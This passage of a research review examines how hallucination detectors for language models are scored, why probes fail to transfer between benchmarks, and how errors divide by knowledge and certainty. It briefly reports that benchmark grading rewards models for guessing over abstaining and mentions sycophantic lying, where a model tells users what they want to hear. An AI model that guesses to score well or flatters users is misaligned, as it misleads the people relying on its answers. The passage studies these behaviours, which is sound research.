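Researchers mostly score detectors by AUC, here the chance that a random bad response gets a higher score than a random good one. Suppose a detector gives two bad responses 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the scores still help separate bad responses from good ones, but the good ones tend to score higher.

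F1 is harder to compare between datasets, because it depends on the cut-off for flagging a response and on the share of responses that are bad. If that share is p, a detector that flags every response has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half the responses are bad and 0.18 when a tenth are.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) recommend using measures of uncertainty to detect errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and outside evidence to detect errors that come from missing or wrong knowledge. They built their own detector for a third type, in which a misleading part of the question distracts the model from something it knows. In one example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars,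 but the model chooses Clapton, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

The detector removes the phrase that most affects the model's choice between two answers, then checks how the model's preference changes. The original answer was probably wrong if the other one gains clear support, and probably right if neither then has clear support. The method reached an AUC of 0.91 on questions whose underlying facts the model had learned. No type of detector was best on every benchmark, which counts against the idea that all hallucinations involve visible uncertainty.

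### Detectors disagree about the same responses

Before comparing failures, we need detectors that agree about one failure. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six types of metric on output from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, HaluEval, and two sets of dialogues based on supplied text, FaithDial and Begin. The metrics mostly correlated weakly with one another, and on Begin one of them, a consistency evaluator, had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts.

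They also compared five metrics with human labels:

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 as judge | Consistency evaluator | Knowledge-BertScore | Q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU part | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Begin, TC part | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Begin, WoW part | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

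Critic is an entailment classifier, Knowledge-BertScore measures similarity to the source, and Q² generates questions about the response and checks the answers against the source. Critic and GPT-4 output yes or no, so their columns show a weighted F1, where guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. The other three columns show the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores 0.50. Only GPT-4 clearly beat guessing on all five sets.

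Critic's results show that the name of a failure is a poor guide to whether a detector will catch it. Critic did well on all three parts of Begin but no better than guessing on HaluEval. It was trained on dialogues, which might explain the poor result on question answering, but HaluEval's dialogues are also conversations based on supplied text. One difference between the benchmarks is that Begin contains responses that dialogue models produced, while ChatGPT was asked to write wrong responses for HaluEval. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that errors written on request can carry traces of how they were made, and they treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

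Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. On two parts of Begin, the correct classifications from the consistency evaluator and Knowledge-BertScore overlapped by more than 80%. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both metrics had flagged every response there, and most of those responses were bad.

Detectors also score abstentions differently. On TruthfulQA, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on Knowledge-BertScore and higher scores from Critic and GPT-4. An answer of "I don't know" has little in common with any reference text, but it makes no false claim.

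These disagreements concern the same responses, so they are not evidence that hallucination is several failures. But they make that question harder to answer, because using different detectors adds noise to any comparison between failures. Current judges are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably agree more closely with people.

### Probes on unfamiliar benchmarks

In a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) trained classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The model judged whether answers to questions were false, and the classifiers were trained to detect its mistakes. The questions came from TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, a set of science answers with planted errors. The classifiers averaged an F1 of about 0.72 on the benchmark they were trained on and 0.44 on the other two. Those trained on TruthfulQA scored about 0.37 on HaluEval,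 and those trained on HaluEval scored 0.42 on TruthfulQA.

The drop in F1 might mean that misconceptions leave a trace of their own, but it could also come from a cut-off that no longer suits the new data or from a different share of errors. Preiß also discarded nine of the ten training runs on ReFact because the classifiers failed completely, so the averages depend almost entirely on the other two benchmarks. The errors were misjudgements of answers that someone else had written, which may leave different traces from a model's own hallucinations.

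*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, for probes trained on TruthfulQA and tested on HaluEval. They scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes retrained on HaluEval scored 0.99, and their weights were almost at right angles to those of the original probes.

An AUC of 0.99 is suspiciously high for a hard problem. Preiß gives a sample HaluEval question about which of two magazines started first. The right answer is "Arthur's Magazine" and the wrong one is "First for Women was started first." If many items look like this, a probe can score well by telling short phrases from full sentences, and there would be no reason to expect it to resemble a probe for misconceptions.

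The paper suggests training on several datasets at once, but results elsewhere are uneven. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trains a detector on all but one dataset to find errors in individual reasoning steps, then tests it on the remaining dataset. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on which dataset was left out.

### "Hallucination neurons" in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied a small set of language model units (fewer than one in a thousand) whose activity predicts wrong answers. They measured how much each unit contributed to the model's computation and trained a classifier that kept only the most useful ones. They did this for five models in six domains, then tested each classifier in every domain.

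The average AUC was 0.783 in the training domain and 0.563 in the others. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28%. Guessing already gives 0.5, so the advantage over guessing is a more informative measure. It fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of about 78%. Leaving out code, which was hard even for classifiers trained on it, barely changes the gap (0.82 against 0.59).

They conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism. The six domains, however, are also six different tasks:

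- answering trivia questions
- identifying the legal holding of a case
- labelling the sentiment of financial sentences
- answering science exam questions
- making moral judgements
- finding security flaws in code

A wrong sentiment label is false only in a loose sense, and few people would call it a hallucination. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured reasoning, but both tests are also multiple choice, so the shared format could explain the transfer equally well.

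Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi see this as a sign of opposing mechanisms. It could also happen if the classifier had only learned to recognise when the model answers "yes", and "yes" was usually wrong about code and usually right about morals. Small samples could also be the cause, since some tests used as few as 26 responses. If half of 26 responses are bad, chance alone can easily produce an AUC from about 0.27 to 0.73.

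Finding different neurons in different domains is also weaker evidence of separate failures than it sounds. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a new random seed, the two sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.47, where 1 means identical sets. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons seem to mark wrong answers rather than cause them, and two domains could have different markers even if their errors had a common cause.

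### Losses when the failure stays the same

ReDeEP is a detector for unfaithfulness that estimates how much a model relies on the supplied text and how much on its own memory. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP had an overall AUC of 0.73 on Llama-2-7B responses in the RAGTruth dataset.

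RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarization and a task in which the model turns structured data into prose. Human annotators marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses as hallucinated in the data task, 52% in question answering and 46% in summarization. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tested a rule that flags every response in the data task and nothing else. Its AUC on the whole dataset was 0.71, almost the same as ReDeEP's. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP's AUC was only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58, so most of its apparent success on the whole dataset could come from recognising the type of prompt.

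They then applied ReDeEP to Dolly, another set of responses based on supplied text, using a different model. The AUC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50, no better than guessing, with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Simple probes did no better when moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, where a linear probe scored 0.51. All these datasets test whether a response agrees with a supplied text, so the drops in performance can't show that unfaithfulness is separate from some other failure.

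Detectors can also fail to transfer within a single domain. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tests detectors on four medical datasets. For the medical model BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on one version of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, scored 0.95 on that version and 0.74 on another. On two sets of medical exam questions, it scored 0.50 and 0.47. The type of question and the source of the answers varied across the four datasets.

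Smaller changes can have little effect on a detector. *HACK* (2025) tested probes that detect errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. Their performance fell by less than 5% when the prompt setting changed.

### Transfer between models

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations in long answers. A language model with web search supplied the labels, which matched a human annotator's in 84% of 50 cases. The researchers trained a probe on each of five models and tested it on text from the other four, which usually lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

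By contrast, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *CHORD* that detectors trained on one model's raw activations failed almost completely on another's, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

These results are compatible because the tests were different. Obeso and colleagues fed the second model's text into the first, so the probe still read activations from the model it was trained on. Deng and colleagues applied the detector to the second model's own activations, where a number in the same position need not have the same meaning. When they instead used simple relations between activations at different words, the AUC rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. That is about as good as perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model's words were according to its own predictions, which scored about 0.63 without any training.

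The small losses in Obeso and colleagues' study are good evidence that different models' fabrications share something another model can detect, but not that fabrication resembles other failures. A model may simply detect that an invented citation doesn't match anything it has learned, whichever model wrote it.

### Evidence that detectors carry over

Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on mathematics problems, which usually offer no names or citations to fabricate. The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 on long factual answers. Its training data included fabricated entities and wrong trivia answers but no mathematics, so this result is one of the better signs that different failures share a signal inside the model.

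The shared signal may be ordinary uncertainty. On the same mathematics problems, semantic entropy scored 0.79 without training on labelled errors. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.85, the same as the linear probe. Uncertainty would link fabrication with ignorance and calculation errors, but not with confident misconceptions. Even for factual answers, probes trained on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

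Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether misleading cues in the training data explain why probes fail to transfer. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer that three small models had given to trivia questions, and the probe had to predict whether the added word was correct. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so neither the word alone nor the answer's length or style could predict whether the word was correct.

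They trained these probes on TriviaQA and tested them on questions from HaluEval and from PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. They compared them with ordinary probes that predict directly whether an answer is correct. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Probe | AUC on TriviaQA | AUC on the two unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Balanced labels | 0.73 | 0.67 |

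The balanced labels gave better transfer in five of six cases. This suggests that failed transfer is partly due to shortcuts in the data, though the two kinds of probe also read activations at different points in the text. The models answered all the questions from memory, so the study measures transfer between tests of factual recall, not between different kinds of failure.

### From RAGTruth to HaluEval, and from recall to unfaithfulness

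In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a detector for unfaithfulness that doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the response. A second model, the observer, reads the document, question and response, and a linear probe reads the observer's activations. They trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tried four observers. The AUC on new RAGTruth responses was between 0.88 and 0.89.

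Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. This is considerable transfer between datasets with different authors and different ways of producing errors, but it is uneven. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogues, yet the probes did worse on HaluEval's summaries than on its dialogues.

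The high scores on question answering may also partly reflect response length, which alone gives an AUC of 0.66 on RAGTruth. If HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, as in the magazine example, flagging long responses would help there too. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only RAGTruth responses of similar length, the AUC of their best probe fell just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. That result doesn't rule out an effect of length on HaluEval.

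Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing two failures. They trained probes to predict whether answers to ordinary questions, given without a supplied document, were correct, and then tested these probes on RAGTruth. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.72, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for similar probes trained on RAGTruth itself. This is roughly what one would expect if factual errors and unfaithfulness were related but distinct. But length alone does about as well as the weaker of the transferred probes, and differences between RAGTruth's tasks could account for more of the transfer. The two sets of probes also read different layers, and one set used a compressed version of the observer.

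*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models represent truth along some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how activations vary together, predicted almost perfectly how well the probes transferred. The paper also finds that training after pretraining separates sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, from other kinds of untruth. If this account is right, whether a detector transfers depends partly on which directions its training data leads it to use, so a single failed transfer can't rule out a shared direction.

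### Changing one thing at a time

Most transfer tests change the failure, subject, format and labelling all at once. The hypothetical AUCs below, for a detector trained on medical fabrications, show why this is a problem.

| Test set | If the failures leave different traces | If they leave the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, medicine | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fabrication, law | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Unfaithfulness, medicine | 0.60 | 0.85 |
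| Unfaithfulness, law | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A study that tests only the first and last rows gets the same result in both cases. Testing the middle rows distinguishes the cases by separating the effect of a new failure from the effect of a new subject.

To fill in such a table, researchers could ask one model questions about medicines and require one-sentence answers. Some questions would ask about obscure facts, some would invite popular misconceptions, some would name medicines that don't exist, and some would ask what a supplied passage states. Every prompt should include a passage of similar length, even if it doesn't answer the question. Otherwise, the detector could use the presence of a passage as a sign of unfaithfulness. Researchers would then repeat the test with another subject and another answer format.

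Tests of whether a detector catches other failures should use errors that the model makes itself, give each set the same share of bad responses, and match good and bad responses for length. The same people should label all the sets by the same rules. Abstentions need a separate category, because Deng and colleagues count them as truthful, while Bhandari and colleagues used automatic labels that count requests for clarification as wrong. A response that both invents a medicine and contradicts the passage should be left out of training, because it shows two failures.

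Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a trivial one, such as their rule based on task type. Here the trivial detectors could use the response's length or wording. If they transfer as well as the probe does, the probe's success isn't evidence of a common trace. With 200 good and 200 bad responses in each set, an AUC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish the two middle rows. The errors in each set could be divided further using Kim and colleagues' distinction between those that rephrasing fixes and those that it doesn't.

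## Do errors with different causes need different remedies?

Errors with different causes often need different remedies. If a model never learned a fact, it needs outside information or has to abstain. If it learned the fact but still answers wrongly, a new prompt, a change to its activations or more reasoning sometimes produces the right answer. How much the remedies differ is uncertain, because researchers mostly decide whether a model has learned a fact by getting it to give the right answer, which is also how they decide whether a remedy worked.

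### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

A model might say that the Java Trench is in the Pacific Ocean because it never learned that the trench is in the Indian Ocean, or because it learned this and failed to use it. In either case, it can be more or less sure of its answer. *HACK* combines these two distinctions into four types of error:

| | Sure of the wrong answer | Unsure of the wrong answer |
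|---|---|---|
| Can produce the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Cannot produce the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" is a poor name for an imitative misconception, although a model that has absorbed a popular mistake would fall into that cell.

The study tested what three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) knew by asking them each question six times. It counted six right answers as knowledge and six wrong answers as a lack of it, and set aside the few questions with mixed results. The models got about 66% of TriviaQA questions right every time and about 30% wrong every time.

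It then asked the known questions again under other prompts. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and some described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models got about 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, another question set. Even prompts that asked for accuracy led to errors. After one of them, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

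The study measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, it used the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer, 9% to 43% had certainty above the cut-off, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

These confident errors do not seem to be random. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the sets of confident errors from two prompt settings overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for equally sized random samples of errors.

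### Remedies for errors made despite knowledge

The study next tried *steering*, which changes a model's activations while it answers. If F is the average activation for right answers and H the average for wrong ones, steering replaces an activation E with

E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the change. Steering supplies no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer in some form. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of the others. The gap appeared in all three models and under all four kinds of prompt.

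This is good evidence that the two groups of errors respond differently, but weaker evidence that they have different mechanisms. The model had already answered every known question correctly six times under another prompt, so a fairly small disturbance might restore the right answer. The six-answer test can also miss knowledge. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of independent attempts, it will fail all six attempts 53% of the time.

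*HACK* also compared methods that make a model abstain when an error seems likely. On errors that models made confidently despite knowing the correct answer, prompting methods did worst, methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best. The certainty methods were almost bound to do poorly, because the study selected these errors for their high certainty. The prompting result is more informative, since it suggests that asking a model to reflect on its answer does little when the model is already sure of it.

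The study's probes also worked well when trained on one kind of prompt and tested on another, even though the prompts mostly produced errors on different questions. Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer may therefore share a pattern in its internal states.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used different tasks to test storage and recall of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To test storage, they gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They sampled eight answers for each task and counted a fact as stored if more than half the answers to either task were right.

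The recall test had four questions, which a model answered without the article. Two might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and two might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to pass the same threshold on all four.

The strongest models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first. So missing knowledge explains only a minority of the errors on these facts.

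Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the counting rule. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on every task and question would seem to store 99% of the facts and recall only 66%. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the rule's actual effect is smaller. The article's text may also contain clues that let a model infer an answer it hasn't stored.

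The effect of reasoning is stronger evidence for different causes. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Here the researchers used one task to label the facts and another to test reasoning as a remedy.

Even if stored facts are easier, that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages. Reasoning added 20.1 points, so it recovered about 55% of the failures even on these obscure subjects.

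The mix of causes also changes with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Studies of small models may therefore overstate how many errors in current models come from missing knowledge.

### When a wrong answer beats the right one

*HACK* and the Wikipedia study used a model's other attempts at a question as evidence that it knew the answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for that evidence in the failed attempt itself. They added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral. If the total was at least 20% and the answer was still wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

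Among nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, these failures made up 16% to 47% of errors, and the share rose with size in both model families. But in about 80% of them, the model's first token fitted the right answer and a later one didn't, as when it answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was representing Adam Smith. The grading also relied on text matching, so it could count a right answer in unexpected wording as an error.

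In the clearer cases, which made up only 3% to 10% of all errors, the model chose a first token that fitted no accepted form of the right answer. In one 9-billion-parameter model, the likeliest first token of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in these cases, compared with 0.78 when the model answered correctly. When the right answer's probability is split between several spellings, the model can choose a wrong answer that has only one. Adding up the probabilities of spellings that share a meaning could fix such an error without supplying any facts.

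Other errors occur when a model knows the relevant facts but fails to apply them together. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, eight model configurations chose the wrong person 2.5% to 37% of the time. The models often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the same facts separately.

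They also wrote 500 everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain both results by the frequency of associations in the training data. Models associate short distances with walking, and relativity with Einstein even in a description of someone who did not formulate it. Their theorem adds little support, because it assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, which nearly implies that the more frequent one wins. But a search engine would probably not help with the car wash question, since the model already has all the information it needs. Advising someone to walk there is also a reasoning error that many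 researchers would not call a hallucination.

### What researchers have been counting

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, that dealt with text and had "hallucination" in the title. Of these, 40% define hallucination as any factual error, 35% as confident or plausible error, 21% as unfaithful output and 4% as inconsistency within a response.

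By the audit's classification, 50 of the papers did not test whether errors persist after a change of wording. Of these, 41 are among the 48 papers that treat errors as at least partly needing outside knowledge or retraining. Several of the 41, such as HaluEval and HalluLens, are benchmarks that propose no remedy, so the omission is less serious than it sounds.

The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

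### The re-asking test

Kim and colleagues propose a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They start with a question the model has answered wrongly. They then ask it in up to 30 other wordings, with several instructions and several settings for randomness. None of these changes is supposed to add information. The results determine one of three labels:

- The error is a *semantic illusion* if any attempt produces the right answer. The name comes from an experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah. "Recoverable error" is a plainer name.
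- The response is *expressed uncertainty* if no attempt is right and the model says at least once that it doesn't know or is unsure.
- The error is a *confabulation* if every attempt is wrong and the model never expresses uncertainty. "Persistent error" is a plainer name, and avoids confusion with fabrication.

They count only recoverable and persistent errors as hallucinations.

The test was applied to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. About ten wordings gave nearly the same labels as the full 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The errors were labelled twice, first with instructions that only asked for an answer, then with an added instruction that let the model say "I don't know".

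Allowing the model to say "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. This suggests that most persistent errors are guesses, and that the model can sometimes recognise them as guesses. The remaining 4% may include misconceptions that the model treats as fact.

The drop does not measure how often permission to say "I don't know" stops a guess, because a single "I don't know" among many wrong attempts is enough to change the label. A model can still guess when given permission to abstain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The labels also do not show whether permission reduces recoverable errors, because one right answer makes an error recoverable, however often the model abstains on other attempts.

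### Fourteen methods on three kinds of error

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of them use some measure of uncertainty. The methods received only the original question, so permission to say "I don't know" affected the labels but not the methods. The seven uncertainty-based methods had these average results:

| | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
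|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, labels without permission | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, labels with permission | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected among those detected, without permission | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Corrected among those detected, with permission | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Recoverable and persistent errors differ much more clearly in correction than in detection. Uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected and 3.9% of the persistent ones, with a standard deviation between methods of about 7 points for each figure. For detection, the standard deviation was between 21 and 34 points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular method. The 50.4% also comes from the small group of errors that remained persistent after permission.

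The detection methods gave their highest scores to responses that expressed uncertainty. This is a failure if only confident errors count as hallucinations, but it may be right if the goal is to find every unreliable response.

Signals from a model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal activations were best at finding persistent errors. Methods that compared several answers corrected the largest number of recoverable errors.

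Three of the 14 methods supply outside knowledge. They corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, while methods that act during generation or check the finished answer corrected almost none. This fits the idea that persistent errors come from missing facts, but even the outside-knowledge methods did better on recoverable errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the supplied material often lacks the needed fact. Persistent errors may also concern more obscure subjects, for which good material is harder to find.

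### Is the difference built into the labels?

An error is recoverable if changing the wording or the randomness ever produces the right answer. Many of the tested remedies also give the model another chance to answer, so we should expect them to work better on recoverable errors because of how those errors are defined.

Kim and colleagues reply that they used the alternative wordings only for labelling and never gave the methods the wordings or the labels. The gap also appears with methods that don't rephrase anything, including those that change decoding or internal states. This rules out a leak from the labels to the methods. But the labels still aren't independent of the outcome, because errors are easier to fix by almost any method on questions that a model sometimes answers correctly.

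A fairer baseline is the share of errors that re-asking alone would correct. For the median recoverable question, 17% of the 30 wordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Asking once more in new words might therefore correct around 15% of recoverable errors and, by definition, no persistent ones. The methods add about 15 points to this baseline for recoverable errors and 4 for persistent errors. This comparison is rough, because it mixes a median with an average and the methods act only on errors they detect, but it suggests that the labelling rule produces a good part of the gap.

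Lucky guesses are a further problem. If a model has no idea of the answer but a 5% chance of hitting it, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses have a 79% chance of including at least one correct answer. Most such questions would count as recoverable even though the model has no relevant knowledge. The risk is greatest when there are few plausible answers, as when a question asks for a month or a country. A model often repeats the same guess when a question is reworded, so 30 wordings give fewer than 30 independent tries, but even ten would produce a lucky success 40% of the time.

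Kim and colleagues checked that the new wordings did not make the right answer more predictable. This addresses the concern that the wordings hinted at the answer, but not the concern that the model guessed it by luck. Agreement between the labels from 10 and from 30 wordings doesn't address luck either, because a model that guesses among a few common answers can produce stable labels.

The threshold in Calderon and colleagues' study is much harder to pass by luck. With the same 5% chance of guessing correctly, a model would get at least five of eight independent answers right only about once in 65,000 trials. Under that rule, a typical recoverable error would not count as stored knowledge. But a high threshold can miss a fact that the model has learned but produces only a third of the time.

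Researchers could measure the effect of luck by asking for the birthdays of people who don't appear in the training data, assigning each person a random date as the "right" answer, and running the re-asking test. Any error that came out as recoverable would be a lucky guess. They could then use questions with a similar number of plausible answers to estimate how many ordinary recoverable errors are also lucky.

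### The case for a common cause

Kalai and colleagues make the strongest case that many of these errors have a common cause. They argue that pretraining produces errors wherever a model can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, and that the usual grading then rewards the model for guessing.

The proof of the inequality uses the language model to classify answers as valid or wrong. For example, a person's birthday has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A date is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. The classifier is tested on a set in which half the items are the right date and half are wrong dates chosen at random.

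If the judge accepts k wrong dates, the model produces each with probability above 1/364, so the model errs more than k/364 of the time. These dates add half as much, k/728, to the judge's error rate, because wrong dates make up half of its test. This gives the factor of 2 in the inequality.

If the judge instead rejects the right date, the model gives that date a probability of at most 1/364. The training data contain only the right date, so a model that is calibrated in the proof's sense puts almost no probability on dates the judge accepts. Nearly all of its probability must therefore be on wrong dates that the judge rejects.

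For example, a model with no information about the person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The judge rejects every date and is wrong on half of its test. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

The inequality means that a model that judges badly must also generate errors, but it doesn't rule out errors from a model that judges well. It therefore doesn't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. For instance, Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble recalling facts in the reverse direction, but picked the right answer from a list equally well in both directions.

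A model can also fail to tell correct text from incorrect text for different reasons. Birthdays have no pattern to learn. In other cases a pattern exists, but the model cannot represent it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. More birthdays in the training data would reduce errors about birthdays, but fixing this error requires a model that uses more of the preceding words.

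The same applies to counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells out the word and counts correctly. The two kinds of error need different remedies, even though one inequality covers both.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Under ordinary grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers who train models to score well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. The version published in Nature is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

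Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 3 points by answering, so it should abstain.

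Suppose the model is 95% confident in a popular misconception. At that confidence, the expected gain from answering is half a point, so the model should repeat the mistake. The new grading would reduce low-confidence guesses, but it would not lower the model's confidence in a false belief. That would require training the model on the true answers or giving it better evidence.

Yeom and colleagues provide some evidence that training after pretraining makes models more confident when they are wrong. When a model chose a first token that didn't fit the right answer, the average probability of that token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 among instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 among base models of the same sizes. This fits a shared effect of training on confidence, although the comparison doesn't show that grading caused it.

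### What the theory leaves to other causes

Misconceptions that a model copies from its training data fit the definition of hallucination that Kalai and colleagues use, but their main theorem assumes error-free training data. They treat false training data as a separate factor, "garbage in, garbage out", and don't analyze it formally. They note that later training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but they expect grading to keep other hallucinations in place, so these errors respond differently to the same stage of training.

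"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists other factors behind errors too. Some answers are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says. Some questions are unlike the training data, and "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be one of them.

The table shows how the theory applies to each failure. Its last column is inferred from the theory and the experiments above, not measured.

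| Failure | Explanation | Likely effect of rewarding abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No pattern to learn, then a reward for guessing | Fewer wrong guesses |
| Fabrication | The same, when the model fills a gap with an invention | Fewer inventions, if the model is unsure |
| Imitative misconception | False training data | Little, if the model is confident |
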